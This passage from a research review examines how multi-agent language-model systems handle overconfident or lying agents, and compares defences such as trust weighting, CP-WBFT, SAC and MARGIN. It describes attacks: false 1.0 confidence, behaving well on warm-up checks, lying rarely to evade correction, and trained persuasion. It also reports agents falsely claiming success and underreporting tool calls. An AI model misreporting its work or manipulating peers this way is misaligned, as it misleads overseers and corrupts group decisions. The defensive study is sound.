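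A group can meet these "safe" conditions and still have its conclusion reversed by the attacker. In the fully connected server group with equal attention, the attacker gets 25% of the attention, which is under the 30% threshold, and its share of the outcome is 47%, so it doesn't dominate by the formula's standard. Yet the four honest agents' belief in failure rises from 40% to about 60%. This reverses their conclusion, because they were never very sure of it. A designer who uses these conditions needs to check both the attacker's share and how far the honest agents start from the decision line.

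### Testing the model on language-model networks

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round debates with six language models, using 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. They prompted the attacker to defend a random wrong answer and rebut the others. The agents never saw the equation, which the researchers fitted afterwards to the agents' reported beliefs.

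The equation fitted closely, accounting on average for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and question set. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it accounted for 77% to 97%. This second test is weaker than it sounds, because beliefs that have mostly settled by round 7 are easy to predict.

The ranking by position is better evidence, because it follows from the theory without any fitting. The researchers measured how often an honest agent switched to a wrong answer when an attacker was present, using only questions that all the honest agents got right without one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% in the fully connected network and 24% with the attacker on a leaf. The researchers varied the attacker's position, the number of agents, and how stubborn and persuasive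 the honest agents were, but they didn't isolate the effect of a higher confidence number.

They also tested a defence that reduces the attention paid to unreliable agents. The system measures each agent's accuracy on ten warm-up questions with known answers and squares it to get the agent's trust weight, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. It then shows the weights to the other agents and tells them to treat trust as the main factor in their decision. A stronger version keeps checking agents on a random 20% of later questions. The table gives the share of right answers lost to the attack.

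| Model | No defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker behaves well at first | Warm-up and later checks, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up works well unless the attacker answers it honestly, in which case it is much worse than no defence. GPT-OSS-120B agents resisted the attack 91% of the time without the defence, but gave in 95% of the time once the system had given the attacker a high trust weight. The trust weight acted as another confidence figure, and was more persuasive because it came from the system. Later checks undo most of the harm, but three of the five models still do worse than with no defence.

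This attacker knew which questions were the warm-up, a worst case that Abedini and colleagues think unlikely in practice. The defence requires an owner that already knows the right answers to a good share of the questions.

### False agreement without a liar

Agents can also make each other falsely certain when all of them are honest. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, simulated four agents searching for a hidden target on a grid of 2,500 cells. Each agent sees only nearby cells, keeps a map of how likely the target is to be in each cell, and walks towards the most likely one. An agent can cover at most about 40% of the grid in the 200 steps allowed, so the agents need each other's findings.

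They weight each other's messages by certainty. The measure is Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c b(c)\ln b(c)$$

which is zero when an agent is sure of one cell $c$ and 7.82 when all 2,500 cells look equally likely. A message's weight is proportional to $1/H$, so it too would grow without limit as the sender approaches certainty. Farr and colleagues therefore cap the weight at 0.8.

The cap limits the influence of each message, but the agents send a new one every step. Suppose an agent hears from two peers with flat maps and one whose map has an entropy of 0.1. Without the cap, the confident peer would get 97.5% of the weight given to messages. With the cap, its message still makes up about 44% of the receiver's new map after one step. If the confident peer sends the same message five times, only about 5% of the receiver's original map is left. The receiver's own entropy has also fallen, so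 its messages carry more weight with the other agents.

The proposed remedy is a communication gate that lets an agent send a message only if its entropy has changed by at least 0.20 since its last message. The results below are for searches in which three of the four agents had to reach the target.

| What agents share | Searches that succeeded | Messages per search | Failed searches that ended in agreement |
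|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7% | 0 | |
| Likeliest cell, every step | 38.8% | 1,891 | 96.9% |
| Five likeliest cells with probabilities, every step | 62.8% | 1,622 | 98.7% |
| The same five cells, only after a change in entropy | 72.3% | 24 | 9.3% |

With constant sharing, almost every failed group agreed while it was failing, so an observer who treated agreement as a sign of success would have missed these failures. The gate sharply reduced this false agreement and raised the success rate, using under 2% as many messages. Successful searches took slightly longer, at 104 steps instead of 96. In a separate set of runs, false agreement fell from 34.0% to 2.4% of all searches, including successful ones.

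The agreement measure calls for some caution because it counts any failed search in which the agents' maps were nearly identical, whether or not the agents were sure of a particular wrong cell. The simulated sensors never report a false sighting, so any confident wrong belief probably grew from the tiny random differences that the researchers added to the starting maps to break ties. If so, the agents became certain of a location without any evidence for it.

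The sender applies this gate to itself, and the gate checks only that the sender's certainty has changed, so it isn't an evidence gate. An agent that falsely claimed to have found the target would report a sharp drop in entropy, which would open the gate and give the message the greatest possible weight. Farr and colleagues did not test such an agent, and they list adversaries among the conditions their network model leaves out.

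### Letting unsure agents abstain

Another way to limit a confident report's influence is to give each voter one vote and use confidence only to decide who votes. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the theorem to agents of mixed ability that abstain when unsure.

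Each agent $i$ has a fixed but unknown chance $p_i$ of answering a two-way question correctly. It practises on $T-1$ questions, learns privately after each one whether it was right, and updates its estimate of its own ability. Its confidence is the probability, given that record, that it is right more than half the time. The group votes only on the final question, number $T$. An agent with no initial leaning that gets three practice questions right and two wrong has a confidence of about 0.65, so it would vote if the confidence threshold were 0.5 and abstain if it were 0.75.

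Write $q_i$ for the probability that agent $i$ votes on that question. Karge proves that the majority is right with a probability of at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,q_i\right)^2}{2\sum_i\left((T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\right)}\right)$$

provided the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones is positive. That lead is the sum in the numerator: an agent that is right 75% of the time adds 0.5 if it votes, and one that is right 35% of the time subtracts 0.3. The denominator bounds how far luck, in practice and in the final vote, can move the result from its expected value.

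The bound is loose. One of Karge's simulated settings has 50 agents, half with an ability of 0.75 and half with 0.35, and 19 practice questions. With a threshold of 0.5, the able agents vote 99% of the time and the weak ones 9%, so correct votes outnumber wrong ones by 11.7 on average. The bound guarantees only a 17% chance of a correct majority, and guaranteeing 95% would take nearly 800 agents. A normal approximation puts the actual chance at about 99%, compared with about 73% if nobody abstains. Groups with abstention also did better in Karge's simulations, except when the threshold was so high that even able agents abstained.

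He also started the agents with wrong estimates of their own ability, so that the able ones underestimated themselves and the weak ones overestimated themselves, and abstention still helped. This is encouraging for faulty agents, since honest practice can correct a bad first estimate. However, the theorem requires the agents' errors to be independent, which is a demanding assumption for language models with similar training.

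The greater difficulty is that each agent decides for itself whether to vote. If the 25 weak agents ignored their practice results and voted anyway, the chance of a correct majority would fall back to about 75%. An attacker that knows the right answer can do more harm by always voting for the wrong one. Each of its votes takes a full point off the correct answer's lead, so 13 attackers would cancel the expected lead from 25 able agents.

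## Measurements of overconfidence in agents that are not attacking

The attackers in those calculations chose what confidence to report. Language-model agents also report too much confidence when nobody has tampered with them, and researchers have measured this overconfidence at several points in an agent's work.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Agents can be more overconfident after finishing a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini agents reviewing their own completed work predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs reduced the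 overconfidence but did not remove it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim success after failing. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, a database shows what each agent changed. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Using a second language model to judge the transcript was a poor safeguard. On another benchmark, the best judge had at most a 65% chance of rating a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing gives 50%. The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence that the agent had done the work.

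### Debaters that both expect to win

A debate has one winner, so two calibrated debaters' stated chances of winning must average 50%, and researchers can measure overconfidence without knowing who won. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy motions between ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Prasad and Nguyen then ran three sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself.

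| Set-up | Mean opening bet | Mean closing bet | Debates ending with both sides above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies that see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

A model debating a copy of itself has no reason to think it is the stronger debater, so that can't explain its overconfidence. Telling the models their true chance of winning corrected their average opening bet, but the average still rose gradually as they argued.

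In a single debate, two calibrated forecasters with different information can both favour themselves, and here each side bet just after writing a speech that its opponent hadn't yet seen. Prasad and Nguyen therefore slightly overstate the problem when they call it mathematically impossible for both sides to be such strong favourites. Over many debates, however, the average must be 50, so a closing average of 83 is 33 points too high.

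The argument also holds despite the study's main weakness, which is that nobody knows who really won the debates. The AI judges disagreed with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, which would justify low bets from models arguing for the motion, but those models didn't bet low.

Evidence that models exaggerate for an audience is weaker. The average opening bet barely changed when the opponent could see it. The study also compared each bet with the private reasoning written alongside it. Where that reasoning included a number, the bet failed to match it in 20.4% of cases when bets were public and 17.6% when copies bet privately. Only 40–50% of the reasoning included a number. Some models wrote openly about placing a strategic bet, so the behaviour exists, but this comparison doesn't show that making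 bets public causes much of it.

Prompting each model to consider why its opponent might win reduced the rise in bets over the debate to about 3 points, but the opening bets still averaged 67.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured agents' confidence in factual judgements, rather than their expectation of winning an argument. An agent's confidence after the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with its first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with being right. Agents that reported confidence of 0.6 to 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those that reported 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time. A confidence-weighted vote would therefore give more weight to the less accurate group.

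Hearing only one side has a similar effect on a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges who consulted a single adviser became more confident, rising from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell. In one of the two debate formats, confidence rose from 58% to 68% and accuracy also rose, so an increase in a listener's confidence does not by itself prove a fault.

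### A wrong answer that arrives first

An agent can also become more certain because another agent has already answered. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 53 factual questions in 1,908 separate trials. In most trials, the prompt included an answer presented as another agent's conclusion. The wrong answers were near misses, such as a publication date where the question asked for the date of an event. Liu planted these answers but did not instruct the model that read them to mislead anyone.

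The table covers trials in which the model could search the web but couldn't open pages or run code.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Answers repeating the wrong claim | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 32.5% | 0% | 45.5 |
| Wrong claim first | 34.0% | 54.2% | 69.2 |
| Wrong claim first, labelled unverified | 33.5% | 49.5% | 63.6 |
| Wrong claim after the model had recorded its own answer | 37.8% | 31.6% | 63.4 |
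| Correct claim first | 99.5% | | 77.2 |

The wrong claim raised the model's confidence by almost 24 points without lowering accuracy, because it mostly replaced other wrong answers. In trials where the model answered before seeing the claim, Liu found that 64 of 141 wrong answers changed to the planted value, but only 2 of 68 right answers did.

This is worse for a group than the flat accuracy suggests. Independent wrong answers tend to scatter and split the vote. If several agents have read the same wrong claim, they make the same error, and each reports higher confidence. Their confidence figures wouldn't help much in spotting the error, since a correct claim produced only 8 points more confidence than a wrong one.

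The model's ability to check accounted for most of the difference. When it could also open pages and run code, it repeated the wrong claim in 4.2% of trials and was right in 95.3%, with a mean confidence of 90.9.

Liu labels all of these results exploratory. The preregistered plan already classed the confidence figures as exploratory, and the other results became so after a check failed. The check required the model to exceed its budget of tool calls in fewer than 5% of trials in each condition, but transcripts showed that it did so in 15.5% of trials overall. Under the plan, Liu should not have run the hypothesis tests after this failure, and he declares this deviation in the paper. The model also reported too few tool calls in 30.4% of trials, and never reported too many.

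Liu also used only one model, and selected questions that the model couldn't answer from memory and that a first page of search results didn't settle. This selection probably made the model more dependent on the claim. The prompts differed in length, so their form may explain some of the difference between early and late claims.

### Memories that turn hearsay into fact

Uncertainty can also be lost between agents, for example when a shared memory stores a guess without its confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loss at other handovers, where one component has several possible answers but the next accepts only a single value, query or action.

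*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) measured overconfidence in mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to condense conversations into stored facts. A remark such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" became a flat statement that Alice's clearance was "admin". Both products turned all five tentative phrasings tested into flat statements. A store that kept the original messages preserved the tentative wording every time.

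In one test with no attacker, a conversation correctly mentioned that Alice was an administrator, but she later lost that status in a session the memory never recorded. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided 16 access requests made in her name. It wrongly granted 11 of them with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated the record and the agent wrongly granted none. Outdated memories are a problem by themselves, but here the rewriting also removed any sign that the fact came from a passing remark.

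Kwon then gave five models the same false claim directly, changing only the wording.

| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% |
| Attributed to a "system of record" | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| "Reportedly" an admin | 68–81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The repeated 81% comes from the mix of requests in the test, so it isn't an estimate of how often such errors occur elsewhere. The comparison between rows is more useful. Plainly expressing doubt made a large difference, while naming a source made little and the word "reportedly" made almost none.

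Adding an "unverified" tag to an otherwise confident record did not work reliably. Telling the agents to distrust the record made them refer every decision to a human, even when the record was correct. Kwon had more success prompting the memory system to keep the speaker's doubt in the stored sentence, which reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Giving the agent an independent staff directory eliminated wrong grants in all three models tested. However, the directory was always right, and the scenarios were few and artificial.

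### Models whose confidence runs against accuracy

Agents can differ widely in how much they exaggerate their confidence. This does more harm to a plain weighted vote than if every agent exaggerated by the same factor, because it changes the relative weights. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) collected programs and stated confidences from 18 models on 144 difficult coding tasks from BigCodeBench. Models with higher average confidence tended to solve fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.69.

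Armstrong also compared pairs of answers to the same task, one right and one wrong. Choosing the more confident model's answer found the right one 42.4% of the time (95% interval 39.0% to 45.6%), which is worse than tossing a coin. Among the nine cloud-hosted models alone, the figure was 45.7%, and its difference from 50% could be due to chance. On two easier sets, HumanEval and MBPP, it was 46.5% and 49.9%. Armstrong doesn't establish why the more confident model was more often wrong, and a different pool of models might not show the same pattern.

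### A correction for each model and confidence band

MARGIN is Armstrong's method for correcting these confidence reports while the system runs. It changes how the program that combines the models' answers interprets their reported confidence, without changing the models themselves.

The program divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For model $i$ and band $k$ it keeps two running averages: $\hat a_{i,k}$, how often the model has been right, and $\bar c_{i,k}$, how confident it has claimed to be. Both start at the midpoint of the band. After the program learns whether an answer was right ($o=1$) or wrong ($o=0$), it updates them:

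$$\hat a_{i,k} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\hat a_{i,k}+\alpha\, o, \qquad \bar c_{i,k} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\bar c_{i,k}+\alpha\, c$$

where $c$ is the confidence stated for that answer. Armstrong sets $\alpha$ to 0.04, so roughly the last 25 answers in a band dominate. The correction factor is the ratio of the two averages:

$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\hat a_{i,k}}{\bar c_{i,k}}$$

An agent whose reports of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, gets a factor of 0.67.

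With only a few answers in a band, this ratio is noisy. The program therefore blends it with $\gamma_i$, the same ratio calculated over all of that model's bands:

$$\gamma^{\text{eff}}_{i,k}=\frac{n}{n+100}\,\gamma_{i,k}+\frac{100}{n+100}\,\gamma_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of checked answers in the band. The corrected confidence is $\gamma^{\text{eff}}_{i,k}\,c$, capped at 1. The program sums the corrected confidences for each answer, as in the plain confidence-weighted vote.

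Suppose the fifth server agent always reports 0.99 and is right 60% of the time. At first, its 0.99 is used unchanged. After 25 typical checked answers it counts as about 0.73, and after 100 as about 0.61. The log-odds rule gave the group a 95% probability of failure with the raw report, but gives about 23% with the report lowered to 0.61.

Armstrong tested the vote with all 18 models, starting without any history.

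| Tasks | Right answer ranked higher in a pair, raw | The same, corrected | Group's chosen answer right, raw | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.5% | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| MBPP | 49.9% | 81.3% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 42.4% | 63.4% | 13.9% | 27.9% |

The improvement in the chosen answer on HumanEval could be due to chance. Ties also complicate the comparison, because raw confidence left the leading answers tied on 60–79% of tasks and a fixed order of model names decided the winner. With random tie-breaking, the correction improves the choice by 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench, all too large to attribute to chance.

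Two programs count as the same answer in this vote only if their text is almost identical, so many answers probably had only one supporter. That would make the vote close to picking the most confident model. Under those conditions, correcting confidence is clearly better than using it raw. Armstrong doesn't show that the correction beats using the strongest model alone, and the code and data aren't public.

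### Stable faults and changing behaviour

MARGIN suits a model that consistently overstates its confidence, and it can also adapt when the questions change. After MARGIN had learned on HumanEval and moved to BigCodeBench, the nine cloud models had a calibration error of 13.0 points with its correction and 66.8 without it. The best of five rival methods reached 15.3. MARGIN's lead depended on this earlier learning. When all the methods started fresh on BigCodeBench, four of the five rivals had lower errors than MARGIN.

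The correction depends heavily on feedback. Armstrong ran a version in which the program received the outcome only for the model with the highest corrected confidence. The error after the same move rose from 13.0 to 46.5 points because the program rarely updated the records of the other models. A group that checks only the answer it acts on would have this problem. Even with full feedback, the correction applies one factor to every report a model makes in a band, so it can't identify which of two 0.99 reports from the same model is wrong.

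All the models in these tests kept the same behaviour throughout, and Armstrong leaves out strategic adaptation. The formula still indicates what an agent could do by changing its behaviour. An agent that reports 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has a factor of 1. If it starts lying on every question at the same confidence, each lie that the program detects multiplies its weight by 0.96. Its first ten lies each count for more than an honest report of 0.6, and it takes 17 detected lies to halve its weight.

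The lying agent could do better by lying less often. If it lies on one question in ten and otherwise behaves as before, its overall accuracy is 81%, and its corrected confidence settles at about 0.81, even on the lies. A reputation learned from past answers has the same weakness if it only tracks averages.

An obvious response is to punish errors faster than the program rewards right answers, as DynaTrust does with its trust scores. Armstrong proves that this biases the estimate even for an honest model. If the true accuracy is $\theta$ and the update rates are $\alpha_{\text{up}}$ after a right answer and $\alpha_{\text{down}}$ after a wrong one, the average estimate settles at

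$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{up}}\,\theta}{\alpha_{\text{up}}\,\theta+\alpha_{\text{down}}(1-\theta)}$$

With rates of 0.02 and 0.08, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 69% of the time. Extra protection against a turncoat therefore makes honest agents look less reliable than they are, and a designer has to decide how much of this underestimation to accept.

The studies of debate, planted answers and memory have a similar limit. They show that an honest agent may exaggerate, repeat a wrong claim with more confidence, or act on a rumour that was stored without its hedge. An attacker can exploit all of these, but would also choose the claim, its wording and when to make it. Kwon's hedge-preserving prompt does not protect against a lie that the attacker states confidently from the start. In a separate test, claims with each of four kinds of forged authority gained wrongful access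 for 83% of requests on all five models.

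## Experiments with agents that lie about their confidence

Researchers have also tested several aggregation rules against agents meant to mislead the group, and the results depend heavily on how aggressive the deception was.

### CP-WBFT: following the most confident agent

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called CP-WBFT, which measures each agent's confidence with a probe and gives more influence to the more confident agents.

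Zheng and colleagues built two probes. For the prompt-level probe, the agent is told to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer. The hidden-state probe instead uses the agent's activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). It takes the activations from one middle layer, averages them over all the tokens of the answer, and compresses the result from about 4,096 numbers to 256. A simple classifier, trained on answers the researchers had already marked, then estimates the probability that the answer is right. On new answers, the classifier was right about 84–85% of the time for maths questions and 93–95% for safety questions.

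The vote has two stages. Each agent first compares its confidence with that of its neighbours in the network and adopts the answer of a neighbour with higher confidence. The program then groups the agents by answer, averages the confidence within each group, and picks the answer with the highest average, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

With that average, a majority no longer protects the group from one overconfident agent. In the server case, "healthy" averages 0.6 and "failed" averages 0.99, so the lone agent's answer wins, and it would still win against a thousand agents reporting 0.98. In a fully connected group, the method amounts to adopting the most confident agent's answer. Chen and colleagues had tried that rule in ReConcile, where it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

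### Six malicious agents that did not lie

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were "malicious" and one was honest. They used ten maths questions from GSM8K and ten prompts from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The table gives the results when every agent could talk to every other.

| Task and probe | Agents right before the vote | Agents right afterwards | Group answer right |
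|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, stated confidence | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Maths, hidden states | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety, stated confidence | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Safety, hidden states | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

With hidden states, the group's answer was also right every time in chains, trees, stars and random networks. Zheng and colleagues present this as tolerance of 85.7% faulty agents, far beyond the classical limit in distributed computing, where fewer than a third can be faulty.

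But the malicious agents were simply weaker models. In the tests of stated confidence, the attackers were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest agent was GPT-4o mini. The hidden-state tests paired Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. In the printed prompts, the researchers ask for a correct answer, and the "attack strategies" they list are different placements of the weak agents in the network. In the first row of the table, the six attackers must have been right at least 65% of the time, since the honest agent gives only one of every seven answers.

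The hidden-state rows have a different problem. An accuracy of 14.3% is one in seven, which is what you would get if the strong agent answered every question correctly and the weak ones answered every question wrongly. Zheng and colleagues had chosen the questions to separate the two models, so the probe had to pick out the one competent agent ten times per task. Even if the questions had been a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

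The comparison with the classical limit doesn't hold either. That limit covers participants that may do anything, including report false confidence, which none of these agents did. The experiment suggests that a group can find its one capable member when the others are merely weak, which is a useful result for systems with faulty agents.

Stated confidence wasn't reliable even for that purpose. On the safety prompts, the vote lowered the agents' accuracy in three of the seven network arrangements. In a star with a weak agent at the centre, accuracy fell from 17.1% to 4.3%.

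### The same method against a false 1.0

Lee and colleagues re-tested CP-WBFT with an agent that does lie. Most of their groups had four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary. On every question, the adversary sent an answer that a weak model had given to a different question, and reported a confidence of 1.0. The agents then exchanged answers for six rounds.

The researchers ran this experiment on a fully connected network, a random network, and a network with the fewest links for which their own method's guarantee holds. They also tested that method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores the sender's stated confidence. The table gives the results for the fully connected network. Its before-and-after columns count the adversary as an agent that is always wrong.

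| Questions | Strong honest model | Agents right before | Agents right after CP-WBFT | Group right, CP-WBFT | Group right, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
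| HMMT-25, three adversaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Across the networks in the main tests, the agents' average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell by between 2.8 and 61.9 points. It usually fell least in the network with the fewest links, presumably because fewer agents received the adversary's messages directly.

Giving an answer to a different question is a very crude attack, so nearly all of the damage came from the reported confidence of 1.0. An honest agent switches only to an answer with strictly higher confidence than its own, so one that also reports 1.0 keeps its answer. This probably explains why the groups held up better on some benchmarks than others, which would mean that the honest agents' own overconfidence protected them.

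The re-test covers only stated confidence. Reporting a confidence of 1.0 wouldn't defeat the hidden-state probe, but the defender would need to read the activations inside the attacker's model. The defender can do this if it runs every agent on its own machines, but not if it accepts outside agents.

### Scoring by the receiver

With $F$ again as the limit on an agent's bad neighbours, SAC works as follows:

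1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. The receiver's own model solves the question independently, compares its solution with each answer it received, and gives that answer a score.
4. The receiver looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards up to $F$ of them, starting with the lowest.
5. The receiver reads the remaining answers, listed from highest to lowest score, and writes a revised answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.
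6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With $F = 3$, it discards the three lowest-scoring answers and keeps the one it scored 0.5, even though it scored its own answer higher. Seven agents and six rounds require 91 calls to a language model for each question.

Discarding messages could split a network into groups that can no longer exchange information. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require that, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside that set. At least one agent's information can then still reach all the others after filtering. A group of seven can meet this requirement for $F$ up to 3, so the method needs an honest majority.

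They also prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The proof concerns only scores, so an agent can still keep a plausible falsehood that scores well. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and remain wrong.

On HMMT-25, a set of competition maths problems, all four honest agents got every problem right before they exchanged any messages. A majority vote at that point would have scored 100%, with four votes against three. After six rounds of SAC, the group scored 93.3%, far better than with CP-WBFT but lower than if it had voted without discussion.

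The adversary's false answers in these tests were also easy for the scorer to detect. A model that can solve a maths problem can usually tell when an answer belongs to a different one. A receiver can also re-solve a maths problem from the question alone, but it can't tell whether a server has failed without taking a reading.

### An insider trained to persuade

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested these defences against a much better liar. In each debate, three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B answered a multiple-choice question over three rounds. A fourth agent, the insider, argued for a particular wrong option. The researchers had trained the insider by having it practise on a model that imitated the honest agents.

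Across 1,200 debates, the insider cut the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Of the earlier attacks reproduced, the strongest cut it to 42.8%. A language model that read the transcripts to find the insider named the right agent in only 13.0% of debates. When no insider was present, it still accused an agent in 20.5% of debates.

To give CP-WBFT a fair chance, Ju and colleagues replaced each agent's stated confidence, which an attacker could set to anything, with the probability the agent's model gave to the option it chose. The program that runs the debate read this probability from the model, so the attacker couldn't raise it by writing "I am certain". In a second experiment, each agent named a number that might span several tokens, so the program took the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) =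 0.6.

Each honest agent then ignored any neighbour whose confidence was below its own. The researchers left out the second stage of CP-WBFT, so the result applies to an adapted version of the method.

The second experiment was a coordination game. The honest agents started at random positions between 0 and 20 on a line and had ten rounds to settle on the same position, while the insider tried to keep them apart.

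| Defence | Debate accuracy, no insider | Debate accuracy, insider | Agreement in the game, no insider | Agreement in the game, insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| Drop outlying answers | 68.4% | 46.1% | | 23.3% |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 67.9% | 32.3% | 71.5% | 13.8% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Honest agents trained on attacks | 71.3% | 68.8% | | |

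Token probabilities recovered only 7 points in the debates, although the set-up favoured the defence. The researchers fixed the insider's option in advance instead of letting its model choose, so the model typically gave that option a low probability. One likely reason for the small recovery is that the filter compares other agents' confidence with the receiver's own. An honest agent that is unsure of its answer therefore accepts nearly every other agent, and unsure agents are also the easiest to persuade.

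SAC did a little better in the debates, but it nearly halved agreement in the coordination game when nobody was attacking. The most effective filter did not use confidence. It removed the dissenting answer with the least support in the debates, and the lowest and highest positions in the game. This filter relies on the honest agents outnumbering the insiders.

Only retraining the honest agents came close to removing the attack. Ju and colleagues collected debates in which the insider had tried to sway the agents, and trained the agents to prefer replies that matched their answer in an undisturbed debate. The training also worked against the strongest earlier attack, with accuracy at 68.1%. Accuracy without an insider rose slightly, which is some reassurance that the training did not make the agents stubborn, even though it rewards them for keeping their original answer whether or not it was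 right. Operators can use this defence only if they can train the honest agents, which rules out most models behind a commercial interface.

The filters might do worse than these figures suggest, because the researchers never trained the insider to evade them. But in the game, the attack had no effect on Gemma-3-12B agents, and it failed when the insider could talk to only one other agent. The second result fits the stubborn-agent model, in which an attacker at the edge of a network has the least influence.

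### Judges and forceful falsehoods

In SAC, each receiver judges an argument, so the method depends on how well a language model resists a forceful one. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested this with questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer neutrally, while another defended a false answer emotionally and without expressing doubt. On a question about a Spanish football club, the correct answer was Real Unión, and the second agent argued for "the legendary club, Real Madrid". A judge read both arguments once, in random order, then chose one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

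The same model played all three roles, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also varied the length limit on each answer from 30 to 300 words.

Counting how often the judge picks the false answer gives the persuasion override rate. Agarwal and Khanna wanted confident mistakes to count for more, so they weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

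$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{judge } i \text{ picks the false answer}]}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $i$ runs over the questions. The confidence $c_i$ is the judge's rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, times the probability its model gives to the option it picked. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

Suppose a judge gets three questions out of ten wrong. Its plain override rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 on those three and 0.5 on the other seven, its weighted rate is 2.7 / 6.2, or about 44%. This is the same arithmetic as in the plain confidence-weighted vote, so the measure indicates what share of its voting weight such a judge would put behind falsehoods. The measure doesn't capture the absolute level of confidence, so a judge that always reports 0.2 gets the same score as one that always reports 1.0 if they make the same mistakes.

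Most of the models had their lowest weighted rates when the answers were 90 to 120 words long. Agarwal and Khanna suggest, as a possible explanation, that very short answers give the judge too little information, while long ones leave room for rhetoric. Most models also did worse on ordinary questions than on the TruthfulQA questions written to trip models up. Phi-4, one of the larger models, stayed fairly confident even when it chose wrongly.

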